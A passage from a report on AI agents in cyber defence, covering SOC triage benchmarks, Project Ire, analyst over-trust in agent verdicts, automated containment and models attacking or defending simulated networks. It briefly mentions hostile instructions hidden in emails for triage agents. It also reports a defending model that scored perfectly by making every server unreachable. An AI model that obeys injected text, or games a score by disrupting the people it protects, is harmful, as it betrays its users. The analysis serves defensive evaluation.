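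The work on the 123 libraries avoided some of these problems. The properties came from existing tests, so Claude did not have to invent them, and the proofs are about the compiled program itself. People still have to check that the descriptions of the processor and of Linux are accurate. Anthropic is publishing many of the materials and has invited others to check them.

The property is also weak. A version of `greet` that calls everyone Ada would satisfy it by exiting normally for every input, and so would a login page that accepts any password. Ruling out such errors requires a written specification of what the program should do, which most software doesn't have.

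Where a specification does exist, a stronger proof is possible. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that the description was accurate, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs. The other 850 or so all differed because of unusual cases that the researchers already knew about.

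## Investigating alerts and suspected malware

Checking code before release cannot keep every attacker out, because some flaws get through and attackers can also log in with stolen passwords. The security operations centre (SOC) is responsible for catching those who get in. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so SOC analysts spend much of their time ruling attacks out.

### From alert to verdict

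*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at one university's security operations centre (SOC) carry out triage, the first stage of investigating an alert. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert because a university computer has contacted a suspicious internet address. The analyst looks up the address in lists of known threats, then searches the SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores the organisation's logs and alerts, to find which internal address made the connection. The network assigns internal addresses temporarily, so the analyst has to check a third system to find which device held the address at the time, and a fourth to find whose device it is. The analyst then decides whether the connection was an attack or something routine, such as a software update, writes a report, and either closes the case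 or passes it to a more senior colleague.

Two of the researchers worked as analysts in that SOC during a 14-month study. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and little time on the decision itself, so they built an agent to do the copying. The agent reads the alert, chooses each search based on the previous results, and drafts a report in the format the analysts already used, but the analyst still makes the decision.

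A triage agent needs the organisation's real logs, sometimes during an attack, whereas a patching agent can work on a disposable copy of a program. Those logs show who signed in, from where and on which device, so a leak would expose staff and help the next intruder. Attackers also write some of what the agent reads, such as the text of their emails, and can hide instructions to the model in it. The university ran its model on its own hardware and gave the agent a fixed set of functions that couldn't change anything, so a failed run wasted an investigation but did not affect the systems.

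### Why agreement with analysts misleads

A security operations center can measure how many alerts an agent handles correctly, how many real attacks it wrongly dismisses, how long it takes to reach a verdict and how often analysts agree with it. Wrong dismissals matter most because analysts may never look at a closed alert again. Speed means little without a count of wrong dismissals, since an agent can be fast by closing alerts without investigating them.

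Scoring agents by how often they agree with an analyst can rank a useless agent above a good one. Suppose a security operations center gets 10,000 alerts a day and ten of them come from real attacks. Software that closes every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.9% of the time. An agent that catches nine of the ten attacks and raises 50 false alarms would agree only 99.5% of the time.

Analysts also make mistakes. Microsoft's malware agent, discussed below, has sometimes been right when it disagreed with a human expert, according to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*. An analyst's agreement is even weaker evidence that an agent is right if the analyst read its verdict first. At the university, analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. They evidently found it useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the verdicts were right.

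### Benchmarks that do part of the investigation

Benchmark designers know which events belong to an attack, so they can count how many the agent misses. But many benchmarks give the agent some of the information an analyst would have to find.

All the evidence in this section comes from *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. It consists of multiple-choice questions about published threat reports and records of what malware did in a sandbox. A model gets full marks only for choosing all the correct options and no others, and a second score gives partial credit. The malware prompts can run to 128,000 tokens, according to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), so the benchmark tests careful reading, but it doesn't test whether a model can decide where to look.

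In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a benchmark of 25 incidents and 135 alerts, giving them the evidence files and the tools to examine them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than older models, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms. But the alert sets were small, and some contained similar numbers of real alerts and false alarms, unlike the queue in a working security operations centre.

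*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires more searching. It uses 57 database tables of logs from eight attacks staged on a fictional company that Microsoft uses for demonstrations. The agent starts from one alert and has to find a fact connected to another alert. In one question, it has to find an account's security identifier. The shortest route takes two searches, first for the user's ID and then for the identifier linked to it, but GPT-4o found the answer by a longer route through two email logs.

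A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer that contains the step before the solution earns 0.4, the step before that 0.16, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 on the 589 test questions, the highest score, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o scored 0.293. Agents had to work out the layout of the tables, and their main difficulty was writing searches that ran. Models whose searches worked more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86.

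The researchers also varied which logs GPT-4o could search. It scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.213 without the alerts, and 0.459 with only the alerts. The difference is exaggerated because the questions were built from the alerts, but it still suggests that agents depend heavily on detection rules to narrow the search. Microsoft has since released CTI-REALM, a benchmark in which agents write such rules.

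*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested AI agents on threat hunting, which means looking for attacks without an alert, a question or any other hint to start from. The agents got between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records and had to flag the malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to flag at least half the malicious events in every category of attack. Opus 4.6 reached that level in five of 13 categories, and the other four models did so in none.

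The benchmark comes from Simbian, a company that sells the kind of scaffold these models lacked. SecurityBrief US quotes Simbian's claim of 95% accuracy in customers' live systems, but that figure has no independent support. If more than 95% of the alerts were harmless, marking every alert harmless would score higher. The published benchmark scores predate the models released in autumn 2026, which probably do better.

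### How agents dismiss real attacks

The benchmark closest to triage is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a staged attack through a working SIEM. Each agent got one alert at a time and chose its own searches before closing the alert or passing it on. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

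The researchers compared their own agent design, AIDA, with five standard ones, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The table shows results for AIDA and three of the standard designs, along with what would happen if someone closed every alert.

| Method | Attacks wrongly closed | Alerts passed to analysts | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| One pass with a few searches | 40.4% | 10.8% | 5,075 |
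| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% | 8.5% | 28,002 |
| Agent writes and answers its own checking questions | 70.2% | 10.9% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% | 33,942 |

The one-pass agent classified 93% of alerts correctly but missed two in five attacks. The more elaborate standard methods used far more computing and did worse.

Agents often mistook an empty search result for proof that nothing had happened. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong thing. In a later test, an attacker was trying long lists of web addresses to see which existed. The agent searched for one exact address, found only the alert it had started from, and closed the case. A search for all of the attacker's requests would probably have revealed the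 pattern.

Asking an agent to review its own verdict also made its decisions less accurate. With one method, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, usually without looking up anything new.

AIDA divides the work among three agents. The first investigates an alert and reaches a verdict. The second, which cannot see the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. The third decides, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough. In one case, the first agent was 95% confident that seven successful email logins within three minutes were an attack. The second pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same and that there had been no failed logins, so the third closed the alert. AIDA took 13 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, so 10,000 alerts a day would cost around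 $1,100.

The headline result overstates how well AIDA performed, however. Two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Someone who flagged every alert from those two rules, and nothing else, would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which beats AIDA. Nobody could have known that in advance, and on another network a broken link might trigger the same alerts. But the researchers had refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, where the same pattern would have helped.

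Better evidence comes from a second recording, on which AIDA was tested without further changes. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 337 alerts. This is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely.

The debate between agents may not be the main reason for AIDA's success. In a test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone scored 0.917 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.952 for all three agents. The difference could be due to chance, and the single agent used less than a fifth of the tokens. Much of the improvement may come from telling the investigator not to treat a search that finds nothing as evidence that an alert is harmless.

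### Project Ire and suspected malware

Some investigations turn up a suspicious file. An expert then has to work out what it would do from the compiled program, which can take hours. No automatic test can determine whether the program is malicious the way a sanitizer can confirm a memory error, because legitimate programs can also contain obfuscated code or contact remote servers.

Microsoft announced Project Ire, an agent that identifies malware, on 5 August 2025, according to Axios. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* says that conventional tools first identify the type of file and map the order in which its parts can run. A language model then examines the program one function at a time, using decompilers (which turn machine code back into readable code) and other tools, and records evidence for each finding. A separate validator compares the final report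 with that evidence and with statements from human experts. In one report, the model took some code for a defence against analysis, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

Microsoft tested Ire on a curated set of Windows drivers and then on nearly 4,000 files that none of its other automated tools could classify. The files in the second set were due for expert review, and all were newer than the models' training data.

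| | Public Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| Harmless files wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |

Recall fell by more than two thirds on the hard files. Catching a quarter of the malware there is still useful, because the existing tools had classified none of it. But Ire's "harmless" verdicts were almost useless. The three rates for the hard files imply that about half of the files Ire cleared were malware, compared with slightly more than half of all the hard files. A SOC could use Ire to choose files to block but should not close a case just because Ire found nothing.

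Ire's 89% precision would fall if malware were rarer, as in the code-review example in the previous section. If only one file in 100 were malware and Ire's error rates stayed the same, about 94% of the files it flagged would be harmless. Microsoft can avoid this by giving Ire only files already under suspicion.

Microsoft says Ire wrote the first report, by a person or a machine, that was strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular malware sample from an advanced hacking group. Little new information about Ire's accuracy has appeared since. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page repeated the results for drivers but left out those for the hard files. Microsoft also said there that Ire "will ship as Binary Analyzer" inside the organisation behind Defender, its family of security products. All of these figures come from Microsoft.

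### Trials with human analysts

Most published trials measure whether analysts work faster with an AI tool, and the tool's vendor is usually involved. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts using Dropzone AI's product finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the study randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the product. Dropzone supported the project, but the Alliance says the company did not influence the findings.

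According to a passage from the study quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the trial covered only alerts that had already been passed on for a person to confirm. The trial therefore can't show how often the product would close an alert about a real attack at the first stage.

Microsoft ran the main trials of its own assistant, Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues had outside participants summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and follow guidance on a response. The assistant made participants faster and more accurate. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports a 22–26% gain in speed, but also reports that experts were about 26% slower on a response task. In working security operations centres, use of the assistant was associated with a 30%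 shorter time to resolve incidents. Teams that adopt such tools early may differ from other teams, so the assistant may not have caused all of that reduction.

No vendor backed the university study. The agent's heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per case. However, the researchers had built the agent, analysts chose when to use it, and the comparison relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took.

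Other claims come only from vendors. Microsoft (2026) says its Phishing Triage Agent saves one American hospital network more than 200 hours a month. In the same announcement, it cites "independent" randomised studies in which analysts' verdicts were 77% more accurate, a figure that matches the result of a trial by a Microsoft employee. No vendor appears to have published how often its agent wrongly dismisses a real attack on a customer's live systems.

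### When analysts trust a "harmless" verdict

That employee's trial is also the best evidence on whether analysts defer to an agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 outside analysts to judge emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. Some saw the agent's verdict and explanation, while a control group worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's 25 emails included two with false verdicts, one clearing a malicious email and the other flagging a harmless email as malicious. The false explanations came from similar emails and contained no obvious contradictions.

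| Planted mistake | Missed with the agent's verdict | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email marked harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email marked malicious | 54% | 48% |

Analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. But a false "harmless" verdict made them nearly three times as likely to miss a malicious email. Each person saw only one such email, so the percentages are rough. Trusting the agent was reasonable on average, because Bono had correctly told participants that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were right.

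Microsoft's product closes emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that the result supports this practice, because analysts who do look at such emails mostly agree with the agent. With this practice, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if the agent made no mistakes. They found 3.1 times as many if a fifth of emails were malicious and the agent had 80% precision and recall. More than four fifths of the gain came from not showing analysts the emails the agent had closed.

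The agent saves work, but its mistakes can let malicious emails through. Of 100 malicious emails that it wrongly cleared, analysts who saw its verdict would catch about 54, and analysts who didn't would catch about 83. Automatic closing would catch none. A SOC that reviews closed cases should therefore hide the agent's verdict until the reviewer has decided. This takes more work, partly because analysts who didn't see the verdict also marked about a third of the harmless emails as malicious.

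Research outside security suggests the same. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which people over-relied on an AI less often when they had to make their own decision before seeing its advice. Explanations could make over-reliance worse, but they helped when checking the answer was much easier than working it out. The university's agent attached a screenshot of each lookup, which makes it quick to confirm what a search returned, but the screenshots don't show whether the agent missed a search it should have run.

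### Choosing which closed cases to review

A SOC that rechecks every alert an agent closes gives up most of the time the agent saved. Checking a random sample gives a fair estimate of how many attacks the agent misses, but the sample may have to be large. If one closed alert in 1,000 hides an attack, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Reviewers would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of containing at least one.

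Reviewers find more mistakes for the same effort when they check suspicious closures instead of random ones. In ALERT-BENCH, about 11% of the alerts that the five standard methods closed were real attacks, but the rate rose to 18% among those closed after the method found no records. Both rates are far higher than a real SOC would see, because the benchmark contains so many attacks, but reviewers could still start with closures where the agent found no records. They could also favour alerts about administrators' accounts, where a missed attack would do the most damage. A sample chosen this way overstates the agent's error rate, so a SOC still needs to review some random closures to estimate it.

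A SOC can also adapt Bono's method by adding records of past attacks to the agent's queue. Staff already know these alerts are real, so they don't have to wait for a new intrusion to find out how many real alerts the agent closes by mistake.

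## Letting software act on an attack

A misclassified alert affects nobody until someone acts on it. If the software that classifies alerts can also disconnect a computer, disable an account, block traffic or stop a payment, a false alarm can interrupt an innocent person's work within seconds.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to judge the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Isolating a receptionist's laptop affects one person and is easy to undo, but isolating the server that checks passwords could stop a whole company from logging in, including the administrator who would have to reconnect it.

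The table applies these criteria to some common actions, ordered roughly from least to most risky. The last column is a suggestion, since the right level depends on the organisation.

| Action | How to undo it | Who is disrupted if it is wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an email or file | Release it | The recipient | Automatic |
| End a user's login sessions | The user logs in again | One person, briefly | Automatic |
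| Block an outside address | Remove the rule | Anyone who uses that service | Automatic, expiring after an hour unless someone extends it |
| Hold a payment | Release it, perhaps after a deadline | The customer and the payee | Automatic hold, but a person decides whether to cancel |
| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it | One person | Automatic, with a quick way to reverse it |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | One person, or every program that logs in with it | Automatic for ordinary staff, a person for the rest |
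| Isolate a server | Reconnect it and restart its services | Everyone who depends on it | A person |
| Delete files or wipe a computer | Restore a backup, if there is one | Whoever needs the data | A person |

Some commercial products already require a person's approval for some actions but not others. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects individual computers, has a setting that lets it remove suspicious files from temporary folders automatically but makes it ask a person before removing files from anywhere else. Analysts can reverse many of its actions.

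*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) sets similar limits on language models. Each agent has a manifest, a file that lists the actions it may request. The model reads a restricted set of logs and returns a report in a fixed format. Separate software rejects the report if the format is wrong or the requested action isn't in the manifest. If the manifest allows only network blocks, hostile text in a log can't make the agent disable an account, but it might still make the agent block the wrong address.

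### A hundred false alarms for nine attacks

Suppose again that a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day and ten of them come from real attacks. Suppose also that a system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 alerts. If it acts on everything it flags, about 100 of its 109 containment actions will affect innocent users.

A second check would reduce mistakes, and a quick way to undo an action would reduce the harm from each one. Suppose the second check clears 90% of the innocent users but wrongly clears one of the nine attacks. Suppose also that someone wrongly cut off loses four hours waiting for the help desk, or 15 minutes if they can reconnect by confirming their identity from another device.

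| Design | Attacks contained | Innocent users hit | Working hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every flag | 9 | 100 | 400 |
| Act on every flag, with quick reversal | 9 | 100 | 25 |
| Act after a second check | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Second check and quick reversal | 8 | 10 | 2.5 |

Quick reversal saves more time than the second check and doesn't let any extra attacks through, so it is the better one to add first. But the reversal has to happen somewhere the intruder can't reach, because an intruder who has taken over a laptop could also click a button on it to reconnect it.

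If a person had to approve all 109 actions, at five minutes each, the work would take about nine hours a day, and attackers could continue while their cases waited. A second check would cut the requests to 18, or an hour and a half of work. The check could be quick, since the three AIDA agents in the previous section took 13 seconds per alert.

### How quickly attackers move

According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they controlled to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells rapid detection and can measure only the intrusions it sees. Even so, a security operations center that takes an hour to approve isolating a computer will often be too late to keep the attack on one machine.

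Faster patching does not remove the need to detect and contain attacks. VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 had been under attack on or before the day their CVE records appeared. Most users could not have installed a fix by then.

AI may be making this worse. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made attack software with cheap open models, which made them faster and more persistent, but they were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Earlier that month, British officials had said that exploitation was not yet rising in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).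 Both statements can be true if attackers mostly use AI to exploit old weaknesses more quickly.

People can also respond fast. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes simultaneous mock attacks by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on two organisations that operate essential services. One security team disconnected the affected machines from the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other never responded, because thousands of false alarms had buried the real alerts. At both organisations, CISA's attackers took over the whole Windows domain, the system that manages accounts and computers.

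Isolating a few machines quickly was therefore not enough. The second organisation had more to gain from automation, but software that acted on its many false alarms could have shut down much of its network. CISA's team also read its security email to see whether anyone had noticed the attack. An intruder with that access could also read approval requests sent by email, and perhaps answer them, so these requests should go through a separate channel.

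### When security software causes the outage

Automatic action has sometimes done harm by repeating a mistake on many computers at once. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to flag a necessary Windows XP file as a virus and quarantine it. Affected computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. Quarantine is usually easy to reverse, but administrators couldn't send a repair to computers that were off the network, so they had to fix many of them in person.

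In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted program shortcuts from people's computers. Microsoft published a script to recreate them, but it restored only some. In April 2025, Microsoft cancelled login tokens that it had mistakenly recorded in its logs. The cancellation set off false warnings that users' credentials had leaked, and administrators reported that many of those users were locked out of their accounts.

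CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024 was much larger, affecting about 8.5 million Windows computers, but they crashed because of a defective update, not because software acted to contain a threat.

The 1% false-alarm rate in the invented example does not reflect this danger. A hundred mistakes spread over a day and across a large company would be a nuisance, but they could close a hospital department if they happened there within a minute. Capping how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would limit the damage, though a fast-spreading attack could also reach the cap. Once the cap is reached, a person should decide whether to isolate more machines.

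Attackers can also set off automatic containment on purpose. For example, if a company disables an account after repeated wrong passwords, anyone who knows a director's username can lock the director out.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers mostly face technical problems and can easily tell whether an exploit has worked. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and a failed defensive action can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and says agentic defence is not ready to be relied on, Martin reports. The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports, though it is also developing Cyber Shield, a programme meant to use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks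 and critical infrastructure.

Chismon is right about servers and company-wide changes, but requiring a person to approve every action seems too strict. By the NCSC's own criteria, holding a suspicious email or ending one login session carries little risk. Waiting for approval could easily do more harm than an occasional mistake.

### Fixed responses and responses chosen by a model

None of those outages involved a frontier model. Automatic containment is older than today's models, and its record is little evidence of how well they would contain attacks. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, introduced in 2022, combines signals from computers, email and user accounts. When it detects an attack such as ransomware with high confidence, it can isolate a device or disable an account, and analysts can reverse the action. It uses machine learning to detect attacks, but Microsoft decided in advance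 which responses it can make.

A frontier model with a command line can write its own firewall rules, change passwords and combine actions in ways nobody listed beforehand. That helps against an unfamiliar attack, but it makes the agent's behaviour harder to test. When a fixed rule causes an outage, engineers can reproduce the mistake and remove the rule, whereas a model may respond differently the next time it receives the same alert.

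*COHORT* (2026) also distinguishes scripted defenders and language models from planning agents, which work from a maintained model of the network, and from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a study of trained agents, shows why stopping attacks is not a sufficient goal. The agent that suffered the least damage from attacks also incurred the highest penalties for its own defensive actions. It chose to wait 85% of the time, compared with 88% for a simple rule-based agent. A variant with lower penalties for defensive actions got the best overall score.

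Some researchers use a language model only as an adviser. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), the defender protects 13 simulated computers and can analyse a machine, remove an intruder's foothold, restore the machine or set up decoys. A language model recommends actions for particular machines, and its recommendations shape the rewards used to train a smaller program to choose actions. Researchers can test the smaller program before anyone uses it, but it may not work well on a network unlike the one it trained on.

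### The bank transfer

Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview "helped to detect and prevent" a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a bank that was using it in a live system. An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic describes the case in one sentence and doesn't name the bank. It also doesn't say whether the model held the payment itself or warned an employee who did, or how many genuine payments were held up.

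A bank can reasonably hold a large payment on fairly weak evidence, because releasing it later is easy and recovering stolen money is hard. If each mistaken hold costs $100 in staff time and annoyance, preventing one theft of $1.5 million would pay for 15,000 mistaken holds. A model that is accurate enough to hold payments might still make far too many mistakes to be used for cutting off servers.

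### Models defending simulated networks

Barbieri and colleagues tested PocketAgents on a small simulated company network, using an attack modelled on the ransomware group DarkSide. In 13 of 18 trials, the agent requested a valid network block that contained the attack. In four, the software rejected the model's report because it was not in the required format, and in one the model chose to do nothing. Rejecting a malformed report protects the business from an unintended action but leaves the attacker free to continue. All 18 trials included an attack, so the test didn't measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

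In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to both attack and defend cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security practice. On a range with 30 machines and no defender, the attacking agent captured 20 of 30 flags (markers that stand for valuable data). When a single defending agent had full control of all the machines, the attacker captured none, and the defender's model use cost $1.31.

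The defender did so by making every server unreachable. A real company would have lost its website and internal systems, but the researchers scored only the flags, so the defender wasn't penalized. A fairer test would include simulated customers and staff, and count it as a failure when they couldn't work.

Two more realistic ranges gave mixed results. The defender got full documentation, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. The researchers ran each defended scenario once with Opus 4.6 and once with alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on a company's own hardware.

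| Range | Defender | Machines taken over | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 09 min |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | None | All 15 | About 48 h in total |
| Two linked organisations | Opus 4.6 | None | 6 h 53 min |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | None | 4 h 39 min |

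On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed every password in the Windows domain but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a new administrator password in the recorded commands and took over the domain. The defence still made the attack take nearly three times as long, which could have given a human team time to step in.

The smaller model detected the attacker on that network after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but did little with the extra time. Four hours in, it disabled password logins on its own machine without first installing the key it would need to log in. This locked it out and left the network undefended for the rest of the run. Someone should have tested the change, or set it to reverse itself after a few minutes unless the agent confirmed it still had access.

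On the range with two linked organisations, Opus 4.6 detected the attack within 32 minutes, blocked the attacker's address 16 minutes later and lost no machines. It probably helped, but one run can't show how much, and the range was already well protected. alias2-mini also lost no machines there, even though it put its firewall rules on the wrong computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Without a defender, the attack had taken far longer than either defended run lasted, though the attacker took three machines in its first session of just over four hours.

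Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work mainly for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, and for the company that supplied the two larger ranges. They still report the failures in enough detail to be useful. Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026, and newer models may avoid some of these mistakes, but attackers will also have newer models.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

The newest models are much better at attacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier AISI range and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with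 a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching or responding. A SOC that spotted the agent in the second hour could have isolated the machine it was using, cancelled stolen credentials or blocked its traffic. The agent would then have had to find another way in while people were looking for it. The test doesn't show whether a SOC would have spotted the agent, or whether the agent could have stayed hidden by working more slowly.

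Other conditions also limit how far the result applies to a real company. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The network had no real users or cloud services and was smaller than most companies' networks. A larger network would have offered more ways in but taken more work to explore.

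The result also gives no reason to assume that a defended network would be safe. CISA's team took over both of its targets, including the one whose staff responded within minutes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older of the two Astra models solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, and the set included evading detection. But the model may have needed several attempts to solve a challenge, and in a real intrusion a failed attempt might alert the SOC.

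Thesis9 reports that the next version of AISI's Zero Energy will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin with a foothold inside it. To learn how a defended network would fare, AISI would also have to add defenders who can act and ordinary users whose work the defenders must not interrupt.

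## Translating C and C++ into Rust

A memory-safe language such as Rust removes many of the flaws attackers use to get in, while containment limits the damage once they are in. But a great deal of critical software is already written in C or C++. Its owners can leave that code alone and write only new code in Rust, harden the old code without changing its language, or translate it into Rust.

### New code, hardened code or translated code

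The best-known evidence for using safe languages only for new code comes from Google. In November 2025 it reported that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019, although Android still contained a great deal of C and C++. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, so recent code holds a disproportionate share of those that remain. Google estimated 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw, and people have had less time to examine that code, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

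Until old code is translated, it remains dangerous if it handles hostile input. One way to harden it is to tell the compiler how long each buffer is. A C function that takes `int *items` and `int n` does not specify that `n` is the length of `items`. If a developer writes `int *__counted_by(n) items` instead, a compiler that supports the annotation can add checks that stop the program before it accesses memory outside the buffer.

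Google DeepMind's CodeMender has added bounds-checking annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. In 2023, attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without their owners doing anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that overflow unexploitable, along with most others in the annotated code. The claim is plausible because the checks work even if nobody knows about the flaw. But they don't stop a program from using memory after releasing it.

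Newer chips can catch both kinds of error. Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* describes memory tagging, which recent iPhones and Macs support. The processor attaches a four-bit tag to each block of memory and to the pointers meant for it, and halts the program if the tags don't match. Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a stray pointer can match by chance. Older computers also lack the feature.

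Translation removes the memory-safety errors themselves, but doing it by hand costs far too much for most owners. Wallach, who manages DARPA's translation programme, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. In the trials described below, models produced a first version for two to eleven cents a line. The two prices don't cover the same work, because the lower one excludes testing the new program, putting it into service and training people to maintain it.

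Most owners of C and C++ code should probably write new code in Rust, harden the old code where they can, and translate the most exposed parts first. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, which turn files and messages from strangers into a program's internal data. Wallach roughly estimates that hand-written parsers account for 80% of the vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in C and C++ programs.

### What C leaves unstated

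A translator has to supply information that the C code doesn't contain. Consider a function that gives a web page a title:

```c
void set_title(struct page *p, char *title);
```

The declaration doesn't reveal whether the page keeps the text or copies it, who must release the memory later, or whether `title` may be empty. C programmers learn this from documentation, from the rest of the code or by making mistakes. In Rust, the declaration itself has to settle the matter:

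```rust
fn set_title(p: &mut Page, title: String)          // takes over the text
fn set_title(p: &mut Page, title: &str)            // only borrows it
fn set_title(p: &mut Page, title: Option<String>)  // may get no text
```

Aliasing, where more than one pointer leads to the same data, also makes translation harder. In C, two parts of a program can hold pointers to the same record and both change it. Safe Rust normally forbids changing data through one reference while another reference to it is in use. A C program in which every object points to its neighbours may therefore need a different design in Rust.

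Sometimes the missing information is in a distant part of the code. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), which describes Intel's translation tool, gives the example of a C data structure containing a pointer to data of no stated type. The pointer leads to a particular kind of table, but only a function elsewhere makes that clear. The tool searches for such functions and shows them to the model before it translates the structure. With that help, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right type in all ten attempts. A wrong choice would cause widespread problems, because every function that uses the structure depends on it.

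### Rules, models and hybrids

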